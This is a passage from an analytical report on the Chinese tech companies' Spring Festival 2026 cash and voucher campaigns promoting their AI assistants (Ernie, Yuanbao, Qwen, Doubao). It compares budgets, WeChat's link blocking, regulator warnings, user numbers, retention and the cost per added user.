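Huanqiu reported on 12 February that Baidu's cloud division had introduced a separate, one-click way for developers and businesses to deploy OpenClaw. These customers were setting up agents for their own purposes, so their use of it is weak evidence of whether ordinary Baidu App users wanted one. Huanqiu had reported in January that Baidu was also testing a group chat in Ernie where several people could talk with several AI agents at once.

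The effect of the red packets is hard to isolate. Any increase in the use of AI in the Baidu App in February may have come partly from the money and partly from curiosity about OpenClaw, the television partnership or the new ERNIE 5.0 model. People also came across Ernie through ordinary holiday searches. Huanqiu describes people who searched for New Year's Eve recipes or suitable greetings and received an answer from Ernie, which could also telephone an older relative with good wishes.

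In another of Huanqiu's examples, a search for advice on Spring Festival red packets also produced an answer from Ernie. Someone looking for the best giveaway, even a rival's, could therefore have used Ernie without taking part in Baidu's campaign.

### Whether the money could create a habit

Citigroup's analysts argued, according to 杨, that the size of the subsidy mattered less than getting people into the habit of using AI. They thought that if people used an assistant frequently for seven to ten days and came to depend on it, far more might keep using it after the holiday than had stayed with earlier internet products. Citigroup also saw the holiday as the first nationwide test of the assistants under real demand, and expected daily use afterwards to distinguish occasional tools from assistants that could become platforms.

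Baidu's 46-day campaign was long enough, at more than four times the upper end of Citigroup's seven-to-ten-day period, and the daily chances and repeated card rounds gave people reasons to return. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, similarly told the Global Times that the companies stood to gain users with a habit of "asking AI first".

Citigroup assumes that people will depend on the assistant, which is what Baidu most needed to achieve. Baidu's eight-day campaign in 2019 was within Citigroup's range, yet it kept few of its extra daily users. That example isn't decisive, because many of those people probably opened the app only on the night of the gala, but it does show that a week of handouts is not enough if people don't find another reason to come back.

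People who linked a bank card for WeChat's red packets could then use WeChat to make payments, but collecting the campaign's cards in Ernie did not prepare people to ask it about train times or a rash. Making couplets and greeting videos was closer to real use of an AI assistant, but most people need a Spring Festival couplet only once a year.

Building a habit is also in some tension with Baidu's wider strategy for Ernie. Huanqiu describes that strategy as a migration that users barely notice, in which they keep searching as before while AI gradually takes over more of the work. These users might use Ernie every day without deciding to, which may suit Baidu better than a conscious habit but doesn't require a red packet. The money was most useful for people who had seen the Ernie button but never had a reason to press it.

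The Global Times also quoted the brokerage Kaiyuan Securities, which expected the handouts to sharply increase downloads and daily users of Ernie and of Tencent's and Alibaba's assistants. The download forecast applies poorly to Ernie, because most people didn't need a new app to use it. Other analysts quoted by the newspaper doubted that people would keep opening the assistants once they had the money.

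Tian Feng, a former head of research at the AI company SenseTime's industry institute, gave a different reason for the giveaways in comments published alongside the article. He argued that red packets would get people to connect their digital wallets to an assistant, so that they could later shop through it without interruption. He described this as a contest between Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, and left Baidu out. The argument applies less well to Baidu because it had given up its payment business, so people who buy something through Ernie will probably use a rival's wallet.

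Semafor reported a more basic doubt from an analyst at the research firm Trivium China, who said on a podcast that business models for AI in China "still haven't been figured out" and that consumer apps had subscriptions but "nobody's paying for them". Ernie's history largely supports this, since Baidu had dropped its subscription after few people paid.

Citigroup was discussing whether people would keep using the assistants and the Trivium analyst whether they would pay, so both could be right. If the campaign attracted lasting users who didn't pay, Baidu's costs could rise without a matching increase in revenue, because every answer requires computing power and may displace search advertising.

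Baidu, however, was relying on advertising rather than subscriptions. An increase of about 5% in its 9.8 billion yuan of AI-native marketing revenue would bring in as much in a year as the entire red-packet pool, before costs. Huanqiu reported that Goldman Sachs analysts thought Baidu's AI business could be worth at least 30% more if search traffic shifted further towards services such as booking hotels and buying tickets. People would then have to trust Ernie with a purchase, which is much more than the campaign required of them.

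## What Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance offered, February 2026

Tencent began paying users of its assistant, Yuanbao, on 1 February 2026, six days after Baidu started handing out red packets. Alibaba followed with Qwen on 6 February and ByteDance with Doubao on 13 February. All three companies wanted people to get used to an AI assistant, but they paid for very different actions. Forwarding a link to a family chat group teaches people little about AI, while telling a chatbot to order a drink at least gets them to try a service the company wants them to use again.

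The three also hoped to reach older people and residents of smaller cities, who have tended to adopt new technology late, according to Caixin's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026). The holiday suits that aim because younger relatives travel home and can show a parent how to claim the money.

### Tencent paid people to open Yuanbao and share it

Tencent put 1 billion yuan (about $144 million) into red packets, twice Baidu's pool. Daily users of its Yuanbao app had risen tenfold after Tencent added DeepSeek's model, but the app still had only about 33 million monthly users in September 2025, Caixin reported. At a staff meeting in January 2026, Tencent admitted that it had entered AI later than its rivals and was still catching up, according to a February 2026 column on the portal Sina.

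Users with version 2.55.0 or later of Yuanbao could claim a cash red packet each day they logged in. They earned extra draws by chatting with the AI or completing other tasks, such as making a picture. The top prize was one of 100 cards worth 10,000 yuan each, 杨 reported. At least 16 people won one on the first day, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. All 100 cards would have cost 1 million yuan, a thousandth of the pool.

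People apparently had to wait a few days to withdraw their winnings, since *Sticking to the principle of "not disturbing users"* (Huang, 2026) gives 4 February as the first day for withdrawals.

Users also got another draw each time a friend claimed a packet through their link, up to 30. Forwarding a link took a few seconds and didn't require using the AI, so it was probably the more tempting way to get extra draws. Links soon filled WeChat groups, and on 2 February Yuanbao's service briefly failed, which Tencent blamed on a surge in traffic.

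Tencent's chairman, Ma Huateng, wanted to repeat the success of WeChat's 2015 red packets. Those packets got people to use WeChat's payment service, but forwarding a Yuanbao link only advertised an AI assistant. The tasks that earned extra draws gave people a reason to try the AI, but they could collect the basic packet each day without asking Yuanbao anything. By November Tencent had substantially cut its spending on Yuanbao because the app had fallen short of the company's early hopes, according to TechNode's *Tencent cuts Yuanbao spending after AI app falls short of expectations* (2026).

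### WeChat blocked the links

Sun (2026) wrote on the business site TMTPost on 2 February that the flood of links had led some people to joke that WeChat's founder, Zhang Xiaolong, would soon shut the scheme down. Two days later WeChat stopped Yuanbao's red-packet links from opening directly. Anyone who tapped one saw a notice that the page induced people to share or follow, and had to copy the address into a browser to continue.

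WeChat said that users had complained, and that Yuanbao's tasks and red packets were inducing people to send links to group chats repeatedly, which amounted to harassment. Huang describes links crowding out conversation in family and homeowners' groups, until some people left or were removed.

Tencent had anticipated the dispute. On 2 February the news outlet The Paper reported on an internal letter defending the campaign because anyone could claim the basic packet without recruiting friends or collecting cards. The preliminary argument was that this made the campaign fundamentally different from the marketing WeChat forbids. That was fair for the basic packet, but it left out the extra draws, which people earned by bringing in friends.

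WeChat and Yuanbao belong to different divisions of Tencent, so the company was in effect enforcing one division's rules against another. Huang argues that exempting Yuanbao would have destroyed the credibility WeChat had built by policing other companies' links. Baidu would have had particular reason to object, because WeChat had blocked Baidu's red-packet links under similar rules in 2019.

Yuanbao's team replied within about 15 minutes that it was urgently changing how sharing worked. Tencent later relaunched the offer as "password red packets", according to Wallstreetcn's *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* (2026), which summarises Morgan Stanley's review of the holiday campaigns. The sender of such a packet typically shares a short phrase, which the recipient enters in the app to claim the money. WeChat then has no link to block, but the recipient has to leave the chat and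 open Yuanbao.

Huang called the block a heavy blow to the campaign. It is hard to judge how much it hurt Tencent. By then Yuanbao had topped Apple's free-app chart in China for four days running, up from between fifth and tenth place, so the links had already had much of their effect.

*Alibaba Rushes to Bolster AI App After Outages* (Chen, 2026) reports that WeChat blocked Ernie's links as well. The article appeared on 6 February, the day Alibaba's campaign opened, and says that Qwen users could not share their campaign code on WeChat either. It doesn't say when the block on Ernie began, and Caixin's, Huang's and Wallstreetcn's accounts of WeChat's action don't mention Ernie's links being blocked. Chen's report is still credible. WeChat explained in Yicai that it restricts links to cash red packets because they encourage constant sharing, and it had just applied that policy to Tencent's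 own app.

The block probably hurt Baidu less than Tencent, because Tencent relied on users to spread Yuanbao to their friends, while Baidu could promote Ernie directly to people already using the Baidu App.

### Alibaba paid people to order through Qwen

Alibaba announced its campaign on 2 February, the day after Tencent's began. It promised 3 billion yuan (about $430 million), three times Tencent's pool and six times Baidu's. Reuters' *Alibaba to spend $431 million for Lunar New Year AI push* (2026) noted that the company had not said whether people would receive cash or coupons. The campaign opened on 6 February and gave out mainly coupons.

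Anyone who updated Alibaba's AI app or invited a new user got a 25-yuan voucher for a free milk tea, valid at more than 300,000 drinks shops, including the chains Heytea and Luckin, according to Caixin's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026). People could also spend it on holiday goods from Taobao Flash Sale, Alibaba's rapid-delivery service. Like Yuanbao, the app rewarded users for recruiting others. The user and the person they invited each got a reward, and anyone who brought in three friends in a day entered a draw for prizes worth up to 10,000 yuan, Chen reported.

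To get the free tea, people had to order it through the chatbot. Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR, describes how this worked. A user told Qwen they wanted a milk tea, and it suggested drinks from nearby shops. The user picked one and said how they liked it, without leaving the app. People with an Alipay account could pay with one tap, and Qwen could work out where to send the order. In a similar example from CGTN, Qwen recommends a film showing, books the tickets and takes payment in one conversation.

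Of the four campaigns, Alibaba's came closest to teaching the habit the company wanted. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told NPR that Alibaba sees the AI model as the starting point for nearly everything else people do online. Alibaba's vouchers let people practise using Qwen this way by ordering tea at the company's expense. Many people buy drinks every week, and those who had ordered through Qwen once knew how to do it again.

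Alibaba's free orders also let people practise ordering through a chatbot without caring about Qwen. NPR interviewed Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver who normally used Doubao. He ordered a free tea through Qwen over the holiday and did not use Qwen again. He is only one user, but his case illustrates the main risk in Alibaba's design, which is that people can learn to order through a chatbot and still see no reason to do it at full price.

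On the opening day of Alibaba's Qwen campaign, so many people took part that users in several parts of China could not open the campaign page. An Alibaba official told Yicai that the company was "urgently adding resources". Some takeaway shops also struggled with the drink orders.

Alibaba's first wave ended at midnight on 12 February. Many users complained that the initial allocation of 21 vouchers, worth 525 yuan in total, was too small, according to Deep News' *Doubao Enters AI Red Packet Competition with Top Prizes Reaching 8888 Yuan*. A second wave offered cash red packets of up to 2,888 yuan. Alibaba had planned to start it on 13 February, but Deep News reported that it started on the evening of the 14th.

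Wallstreetcn reports that Alibaba extended the vouchers' expiry date from 23 to 28 February and later to 3 March, and accepted them for cinema tickets, flights and hotels as well as food and drink. Ticket and hotel purchases were closer than tea orders to the bookings that Alibaba and Baidu both hoped to handle through AI.

### ByteDance paid people to make greetings and watch the gala

ByteDance started last and had the least need to spend on promotion. 杨 reported in early February that Doubao already had 163 million monthly users. The Sina column cited a person close to ByteDance who said the company had spent less on marketing Doubao than on any of its other products to reach 100 million daily users.

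From 13 to 16 February, Doubao users could enter a draw for up to 8,888 yuan in cash after making something with the app, such as a written greeting, a New Year portrait or a short video. According to Deep News, most people reported winning between 0.1 and 8.88 yuan, often 1.66 or 1.88 yuan, and a few won 66.6 or 88.8 yuan.

Under these rules, people had to try the AI before they could win anything, which Tencent did not require for its basic packet. The tasks were as closely tied to the holiday as Baidu's, but ByteDance timed two releases to coincide with the campaign. It launched a new video model, Seedance 2.0, on 12 February and a new version of Doubao's own model two days later, so people who came for the money could also see the latest features.

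The second part of ByteDance's campaign ran during the CCTV gala on 16 February. ByteDance was already the show's AI cloud partner, and Sun describes Doubao as the gala's core interactive tool. Viewers could enter three rounds of draws for cash and more than 100,000 gadgets. The prizes included humanoid robots, drones, electric cars and 3D printers, according to The Information's *China's AI Giveaway War* (2026).

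The draws mainly taught people to open an app at the right moment, as Baidu's gala campaign had seven years earlier. But the show put Doubao in front of whole families at once, and ByteDance did not have to rely on links that WeChat could block. The gala also suited Doubao's existing audience. The Sina column reports that older people and children made up a noticeable part of its daily users, and that families were talking about it in their group chats.

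### How the four designs compare

| Assistant | Dates in 2026 | Announced budget | Main reward | What users had to do | Main channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie (Baidu) | 26 January–12 March | 500 million yuan | Cash | Try AI effects, collect cards | Baidu App |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 1–17 February | 1 billion yuan | Cash, up to 10,000 yuan | Log in daily; complete AI tasks or share for extra draws | Yuanbao app and WeChat groups |
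| Qwen (Alibaba) | 6 February–3 March, when the vouchers expired | 3 billion yuan | 25-yuan vouchers, later also cash up to 2,888 yuan | Update the app or invite someone, then order through the chatbot | Qwen app, linked to Alibaba's shopping, travel and payment services |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 13–16 February | No overall figure | Cash up to 8,888 yuan, and gadgets | Make greetings or pictures; enter draws during the gala | Doubao app and CCTV gala |

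Two entries are uncertain. Wallstreetcn gives 23 February as the end date of Tencent's campaign, while 杨 and Caixin both give 17 February. Tencent may have extended the campaign, or the later date may have been the deadline for using winnings. Wallstreetcn also says that Baidu gave out red packets in the standalone Ernie app as well as the Baidu App. If so, the campaign could have brought the standalone app some users directly.

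Baidu's rivals also spent their money much faster. If Tencent paid out its whole pool over 17 days, it spent about 59 million yuan a day, more than five times Baidu's daily average of 11 million. In early February, Yuanbao was offering users more money than Ernie, and from 6 February Qwen was offering them a free drink.

Baidu's design most resembled ByteDance's. Alibaba paid people to practise buying things through an assistant. Goldman Sachs analysts thought the value of Baidu's AI business might depend on that sort of use. Baidu has no payment service and relies on partners to supply the goods, so it would have found Alibaba's campaign harder to copy.

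### Why the totals range from 4.5 billion to more than 8 billion yuan

Press reports gave two totals for the holiday. The lower one, 4.5 billion yuan, is the sum of the pools that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba announced. The Asia Society lists the same three pools. The higher one is Morgan Stanley's estimate of what those three companies and ByteDance spent on promotion, which NPR reports as more than $1.1 billion.

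| Company | Announced pool, billion yuan | Amount in Morgan Stanley's review, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tencent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | 3.0 | More than 5.0 |
| ByteDance | None | More than 1.5 |
| Total | 4.5 | More than 8.0 |

More than half of the difference comes from Alibaba. Morgan Stanley multiplied the roughly 200 million orders placed through Qwen from 6 to 23 February by 25 yuan, which gives 5 billion yuan, then added an allowance for other marketing costs. About 120 million of those orders came in the first week. At 25 yuan each, they would have used up Alibaba's announced 3 billion yuan by 12 February, and everything it gave away afterwards would have been on top of that budget.

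The assumed cost to Alibaba of 25 yuan per order may be too high, because some people probably ordered without a voucher or bought something cheaper. If the average cost was 15 yuan, for example, 200 million orders would have cost 3 billion yuan, the amount Alibaba had promised. The shops may also have borne part of the discount. But the calculation stops on 23 February, and people could use vouchers for another eight days.

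Each tea ordered through Taobao Flash Sale was also a sale for Alibaba's delivery business, which had been in a price war with Meituan and JD.com since 2025. Alibaba might therefore have spent some of the 5 billion yuan on delivery discounts even without Qwen, which makes the figure hard to compare with Baidu's spending on Ernie.

ByteDance accounts for the rest of the difference. Morgan Stanley valued its gala prizes alone at about 1.5 billion yuan and thought its total spending was far higher. The prize estimate averages 15,000 yuan for each of the 100,000 prizes, which is high for a list that included smart speakers, even alongside robots and cars. The estimate may reflect retail prices, and ByteDance could have paid less if manufacturers discounted goods in return for publicity.

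Morgan Stanley appears to have repeated the announced pools for Tencent and Baidu, so its total is not evidence that Baidu paid out the full 500 million yuan. If the figures are taken at face value, Baidu's pool was 11% of the lower total and about 6% of the higher one. Baidu's true share may have been even smaller, because ByteDance probably spent well over 1.5 billion yuan.

### The market regulator's meeting

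On Friday 13 February, the day Doubao's red packets began, China's market regulator summoned seven internet platforms and warned them about cutthroat competition and aggressive promotions. According to Caixin's *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (2026), they were Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, JD.com, Meituan, ByteDance's short-video app Douyin, and Alibaba's Taobao Flash Sale.

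The regulator published its statement on 14 February (Cheng Yu, 2026, *Market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions, cutthroat competition*, China Daily). Some accounts, including an AI-generated timeline attached to Caixin's later overview of the campaigns, date the meeting itself to that day.

The State Administration for Market Regulation told the companies to obey the laws on unfair competition, prices, consumer rights and e-commerce, including in their promotions. It also told them to eliminate "involutionary" competition, a common term in China for rivalry so intense that it reduces profits without producing much innovation.

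The statement does not mention AI, red packets or any individual campaign, judging by the close translation in Wallstreetcn's *The State Administration for Market Regulation interviewed platform companies* (2026). It is therefore unclear how far the warning concerned the AI giveaways.

Food delivery was one likely target. The regulator had called in JD.com, Meituan and the delivery service Ele.me over that business in May and July 2025, and JD.com and Meituan were now back, along with Taobao Flash Sale. But Baidu and Tencent had not been at those meetings, and both were running large cash giveaways for their assistants. Their presence suggests that the regulator had the red packets in mind too. Alibaba's tea vouchers could have worried it for both reasons, because they promoted an AI app by subsidising deliveries.

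The regulator also released new antitrust guidelines on 14 February. They again apply to platforms in general and cover eight areas of risk, including below-cost pricing and deals that tie a seller to one platform.

The companies continued their AI campaigns after the meeting. ByteDance held its gala draws three days later, Alibaba extended its vouchers into March, and Baidu's red-packet campaign was due to run for another month.

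## What the holiday figures show for Ernie and its rivals

In early March 2026, while Baidu was still handing out red packets, the press reported that Morgan Stanley analysts had reviewed the holiday campaigns. They used QuestMobile's estimates to compare how many people each assistant attracted, how long they spent in the app and how many kept using it. Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao appeared in every ranking, but Ernie appeared in none. Wallstreetcn reported the bank's view that Baidu was "almost absent from this battle". Three weeks earlier, Baidu had announced that Ernie Assistant's monthly users had quadrupled in a year. The accounts seem to conflict mainly because they describe different products.

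### Peak audiences

QuestMobile's estimates put the standalone Ernie app far behind the other three.

| App | Daily users beforehand | Peak daily users | When it peaked | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 84 million (10 February) | 144.5 million | 16 February | 72% |
| Qwen | About 17 million | 73.5 million | 7 February | 332% |
| Yuanbao | 7 million (January) | 40.5 million | 16 February | 479% |
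| Standalone Ernie app | 627,000 (average for the year to date) | 826,000 | Probably the week of 9–15 February | 32% |

At its peak, the standalone Ernie app had one daily user for every 49 on Yuanbao and every 175 on Doubao. It also grew the least in percentage terms, even though starting from a tiny base should have made rapid growth easier.

Ernie's weekly users peaked at 3.4 million between 9 and 15 February, compared with an average of 2.2 million for the year to date. The next week they fell 27%, to about 2.5 million, and daily users fell 18%, to about 680,000. Baidu was still paying people to use Ernie that week, so the end of the payments can't explain the fall.

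The baseline may be slightly lower than the 2.2 million average. If that average covers all seven weeks from 5 January to 22 February, it includes the peak, and the five weeks before the peak averaged about 1.9 million. On either baseline, the app lost between 60% and 80% of its extra weekly users within a week.

The newcomers also used the app very little. If the 826,000 is a daily average for the peak week, the app gained about 1.2 million weekly users and 200,000 daily users, so the average newcomer opened it on little more than one day that week. The app's typical weekly user opened it on about two days a week, while Doubao's typical weekly user opened Doubao on more than three.

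Most of Baidu's campaign ran in the Baidu App. Wallstreetcn reports that the app's daily and weekly users had also fallen week by week since the start of the year, but doesn't give the size of the decline. Baidu seems to have been worried about its mobile products already. On 10 February DoNews reported that Robin Li's internal goals for 2026 included a recovery of the company's "mobile ecosystem".

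The decline is only weak evidence about the effect of the red packets. People may search less as offices and schools close for the holiday, and the fall might have been steeper without the campaign. Many participants would have opened the Baidu App that day anyway. A regular user of the app who pressed the Ernie button for the first time would add to Ernie Assistant's user count but not to the Baidu App's.

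A second data company, the Chinese firm MoonFox, saw a similar pattern for Ernie. Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance comes out on top in China's Lunar New Year battle* (2026), which draws on MoonFox's figures, describes a brief boom in Ernie downloads and a quick drop in its ranking after the holiday. So some people installed the standalone app even though they could take part without it. MoonFox ranked Yuanbao second to Doubao in new users, while Morgan Stanley ranked Qwen second, but neither placed Ernie near the top.

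The estimates for the larger apps are uncertain too. Tencent said that Yuanbao had passed 50 million daily users, at least 23% above QuestMobile's peak, and reached 114 million monthly users. Tencent may have counted people who used Yuanbao inside WeChat, where the chatbot is also available, according to Michigan Public. For Doubao, QuestMobile's 84 million on 10 February is much closer to the 100 million that 36Kr reported in December than to the 25 million implied by AICPB's data.

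Wallstreetcn's figure of 17 million for Qwen's average weekly users in the year to date cannot be right as described. QuestMobile estimated that the app had 134 million, 165 million and 127 million weekly users in the three weeks from 2 to 22 February. Even if nobody had used Qwen in the other four full weeks, the average would have been about 61 million. The 17 million figure probably predates the campaign, and Ernie's "year to date" average may too.

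### Time spent, orders and early retention

Average daily time per user fell in all three larger apps. Doubao's fell 15%, from 10.2 minutes to 8.7, in the week of the CCTV gala. Yuanbao's was about 6.5 minutes over three weeks in February, 32% less than in January. Qwen's fell from 6.3 minutes before the campaign to 3 minutes in the week of 16 February. Wallstreetcn gives no equivalent figure for Ernie.

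Average time per user can fall without existing users losing interest. Suppose 17 million people who spend 6.3 minutes a day in Qwen are joined by 40 million who spend two minutes ordering tea. The average drops to 3.3 minutes, even though the original users behave as before. Time spent is also an odd measure for an assistant meant to save people effort, since a ten-minute drink order probably indicates a problem. Morgan Stanley, however, saw Qwen's short visits as a sign that people had come to place an order and use a coupon, not as a success.

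QuestMobile counted 14.8 million of Qwen's 58.5 million users on opening day, 6 February, as participants in the campaign. The next day it counted 19.7 million of 73.5 million, again about a quarter. The 43.7 million users who didn't take part on opening day were well over twice the app's usual audience. Some had probably come for the tea and given up because the campaign page kept failing. Others may have been curious about an app that was suddenly in the news.

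Orders placed through Qwen are the best evidence that any of the campaigns got people to do something useful with an assistant. The roughly 200 million orders from 6 to 23 February included 102 million drinks. More than 4 million people aged 60 or over placed an order, and nearly half of all orders came from counties and rural areas. Alibaba therefore reached the older and small-town users all the companies wanted.

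Most of these customers did not order often. By 17 February more than 130 million people had made their first AI-assisted purchase through Qwen. Even if they had placed all 200 million orders, they would have averaged only about 1.5 each. Many evidently stopped after a drink or two, despite having more vouchers.

Wallstreetcn also reports that flight orders through Qwen rose 540% from the previous month, hotel orders 161% and tourist-attraction ticket orders 2,429%. These increases are less impressive than they look, because travel bookings rise before Spring Festival anyway and orders through Qwen probably started from a low level, as Alibaba had only recently begun promoting it for travel booking.

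Morgan Stanley ranked Qwen first for early retention, Doubao second and Yuanbao last. Yuanbao's daily users fell almost to their starting level, according to Wallstreetcn's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026). Doubao lost many of its gala-night visitors but settled above its earlier level. Qwen also stayed well above its starting level, but the analysts acknowledged that Alibaba's vouchers might be holding its numbers up. Alibaba had extended the vouchers to 3 March, the day both Wallstreetcn articles appeared.

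Weekly totals hid some of Yuanbao's losses. New Year's Eve fell on a Monday, so everyone who opened the app that night counted in that week's total. Yuanbao's weekly audience peaked at 56 million in the same week that its daily audience began to collapse.

The review came too early to measure ordinary retention for Ernie, because Baidu's payments continued until 12 March and anyone who opened Ernie before then might still have been collecting money. The standalone app's 27% fall in weekly users in the week of 16 February was a bad sign, but Qwen's weekly users fell by 23% that week and Morgan Stanley still ranked Qwen first for retention. Unlike Ernie, Qwen had first grown to many times its starting level.

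### Baidu's fourfold claim

Baidu gave the more favourable account of Ernie's holiday. On 10 February the company said that, since the start of the red-packet campaign, Ernie Assistant's monthly active users had grown fourfold compared with a year earlier. It also said that image generation had grown 50 times, video generation 40 times, and use of the feature that makes phone calls for users nearly fourfold. Huanqiu, which reported the statement two days later, gives no absolute figures for these features and no total for interactions with the assistant.

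The Chinese phrase "增长4倍" strictly means an increase of four times the original amount, to a total of five times the original, but many writers use it to mean a total of four times the original. English-language accounts generally use the lower figure.

The figures don't show that people were moving from holiday curiosity to frequent, practical use, as Huanqiu concluded. Baidu's campaign rewarded people for trying AI effects, so the number of pictures and videos was almost certain to rise while it lasted. *Seedance 2.0 boosted the rapid growth of tofu buns after the festival* (2026), a review by the app-data firm Diandian Data whose English title mistranslates Doubao as "tofu buns", lists video generation among the tasks people had to do for a share of the money. Telephone calls grew only about as fast as the number of users, so the average user was making roughly as many as before.

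The comparison with February 2025 is an even bigger problem because Baidu had since dropped its subscription, redesigned its search page and promoted Ernie Assistant across its products. The fourfold figure includes any growth from those changes as well as whatever the red packets added in their first two weeks.

The claim could be true if the campaign succeeded, if it had no effect, or even if the number of users fell. Baidu counted 202 million monthly users in December 2025, the month before the campaign started. Whether the claim implies a rise or a fall since then depends on the size of the audience a year earlier, and the table uses invented figures for that number.

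| Assumed monthly users a year earlier | Four times as many | Change since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 million | 180 million | Down 22 million |
| 50.5 million | 202 million | None |
| 60 million | 240 million | Up 38 million |

The timing makes a monthly figure even harder to interpret. The campaign was 16 days old on 10 February, so if Baidu counted everyone who had used the assistant in the previous 30 days, 14 of those days came before it began. Many of those counted may never have seen the offer.

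A weekly count of the people who asked Ernie Assistant a question would be much more useful. Baidu could publish it for the three weeks before 26 January, the weeks of the campaign, and several weeks after 12 March. The change from the first period to the last would give a rough idea of how many users the campaign had added. It would still include people who came for OpenClaw or the new ERNIE 5.0 model. Baidu could account for them only if it had also withheld the offer from a random group of Baidu App users and could compare that group with those who received it.

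Baidu's claim became more confusing as other publications repeated it. Deep News' *Baidu's AI Business Emerges as Core Revenue Driver in Pivotal 2025*, an account of the company's annual results, mentions the fourfold growth directly after the figure of 202 million users for December. A hurried reader could conclude that the audience had grown from 202 million to 808 million, well above the 679 million monthly users of the Baidu App, where most people find the assistant.

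Baidu mentioned neither the fourfold growth nor the red packets in the operational highlights of its English results release of 26 February. The release covered the last quarter of 2025, but the highlights also included January's update to ERNIE 5.0 and robotaxi figures up to February 2026, so the company was willing to include more recent news.

### How both accounts can be true

QuestMobile's figures for Ernie cover the standalone app, while Baidu's cover the assistant, which most people probably reach through search. Even at its peak, the app's weekly audience was less than 2% of the assistant's monthly total, so Baidu's figure would not have changed noticeably if the app's audience had doubled or disappeared.

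QuestMobile usually makes this separation. In its report on the first half of 2026, the firm counted "AI-native" apps separately from AI plugins and the AI built into phones, according to TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026). The method suits Doubao, which most people seem to use as a standalone app, but it leaves out much of Ernie's audience.

This method also misses some ByteDance and Tencent users. People can message Doubao inside Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app, and use Yuanbao in WeChat. So the app figures probably understate the use of all three assistants, but Ernie's by far the most.

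Ernie Assistant could also have grown while the Baidu App shrank. For example, if the app's monthly users fell 2%, from 679 million to 665 million, while the share who pressed the Ernie button rose from 30% to 33%, the assistant's audience would grow from 204 million to about 220 million. QuestMobile's lower count for the app and Baidu's higher count for the assistant would then both be correct.

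Neither set of numbers includes a separate count of the people the campaign was meant to reach, who had seen the Ernie button but never had a reason to press it. To count them, Baidu would have to separate first-time users from regular ones, and people who asked a question from those who only opened a game. It would then have to check how many came back after the payments stopped.

### The cost of an added daily user

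Dividing each company's spending by its increase in daily users gives a simple comparison of the campaigns. The table uses Morgan Stanley's spending figures and the QuestMobile estimates above.

| App | Spending, yuan | Daily users added at the peak | Cost of each, yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 1.5 billion (minimum) | 60.5 million | 25 |
| Yuanbao | 1 billion | 33.5 million | 30 |
| Qwen | 5 billion (minimum) | 56.5 million | 88 |
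| Standalone Ernie app | 500 million | 199,000 | About 2,500 |

On this measure, Baidu paid about 100 times as much as ByteDance for each extra user, but the measure divides the whole campaign's 500 million yuan by the 199,000 users added to the standalone app alone. Most of the campaign ran in the Baidu App. If 1% of the money, 5 million yuan, went to people using the standalone app, Baidu paid about 25 yuan for each user added there, the same as ByteDance paid for Doubao. Baidu has not published the split, so the true figure could be anywhere between 25 and about 2,500 yuan.

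The calculation also includes money Baidu had not yet spent. The standalone app's audience peaked with more than three weeks of the campaign left, and Baidu may not have paid out the full 500 million yuan it announced.

A fairer calculation would count everyone who started using Ernie through either the standalone app or Ernie Assistant. Baidu would have needed nearly 17 million extra daily users across the two to match Yuanbao's 30 yuan per user, and fewer than 6 million to match Qwen. The Qwen figure, about 3% of the assistant's monthly users in December, seems possible, but the only published turnout is the roughly one million people who took part at the start. If all of them had been new to Ernie and had come back every day, each would have cost Baidu about 500 yuan.

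The costs for the other companies are approximate. Diandian Data cites DataEye Research Institute estimates of 6 billion yuan for Qwen and 1.5 billion to 2 billion for Doubao. These would raise Qwen's cost to 106 yuan per added user and could raise Doubao's to 33, slightly above Yuanbao's. With Alibaba's announced budget of 3 billion yuan, Qwen's cost would be 53 yuan. DataEye's total for the three companies may be unreliable, because it exceeds 10 billion yuan while the separate estimates add up to 9 billion at most.

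Qwen's figure is also distorted because the app peaked on the second day of the campaign, while the 5 billion yuan covers orders up to 23 February. Much of that money bought drinks and meals for people who were already using the app.

A low cost per added user at the peak is a poor guide to a campaign's value. Baidu's 2019 gala campaign cost less than 14 yuan for each daily user added at its peak, lower than the figure for any app in the table, but an estimated 270 yuan for each one who stayed. The same may be true of Yuanbao, because Tencent spent only 30 yuan to attract each extra daily user but kept very few of them.

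### Why Ernie's showing was weak

Baidu's smaller budget, the simplest explanation for the standalone app's poor result, can account for only a little of the gap with Tencent. Tencent offered twice as much money and added about 170 times as many daily users. It also spent faster, at four times Baidu's daily rate if Tencent's campaign ran until 23 February, but even that leaves most of the difference unexplained.

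Ant Group gave each new user of its health assistant a 16.80-yuan red packet over the holiday, and Diandian Data estimates that people downloaded the app more than 9.6 million times. Paying for 9.6 million downloads would have cost about 161 million yuan, less than a third of Baidu's pool. Ant also had publicity from state television, and a download is worth less than a regular user, but 500 million yuan would have been enough to offer nearly 30 million people the same sum for installing the standalone Ernie app. Baidu instead spread its money over small packets and a few large prizes, mostly for people who already had the Baidu App.

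The size of an offer may matter more when several companies are competing. Someone with a few minutes to collect rewards would naturally start with a 25-yuan drink voucher and might never get to a packet worth a few cents. But the rival offers don't seem to have drawn people away from the standalone Ernie app at first. Its weekly audience peaked two weeks after Baidu's campaign opened, in the same week as Qwen's and long after Baidu had lost its head start. People trying several assistants for the rewards may have tried Ernie too.

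ByteDance benefited from the CCTV gala. Doubao gained 60.5 million daily users between 10 February and the night of the show, and Diandian Data found that people over 50 made up an unusually large share of its audience. Baidu had only Beijing Television's gala, which Diandian Data dates to 17 February, and the standalone Ernie app lost weekly users that week. But companies could attract a large audience without the CCTV show. Qwen peaked nine days before it, and Yuanbao, which was not the show's partner, reached 40.5 million daily users that night. The CCTV gala might have given Ernie a much higher peak, but Baidu had learned in 2019 that such an audience could leave quickly.

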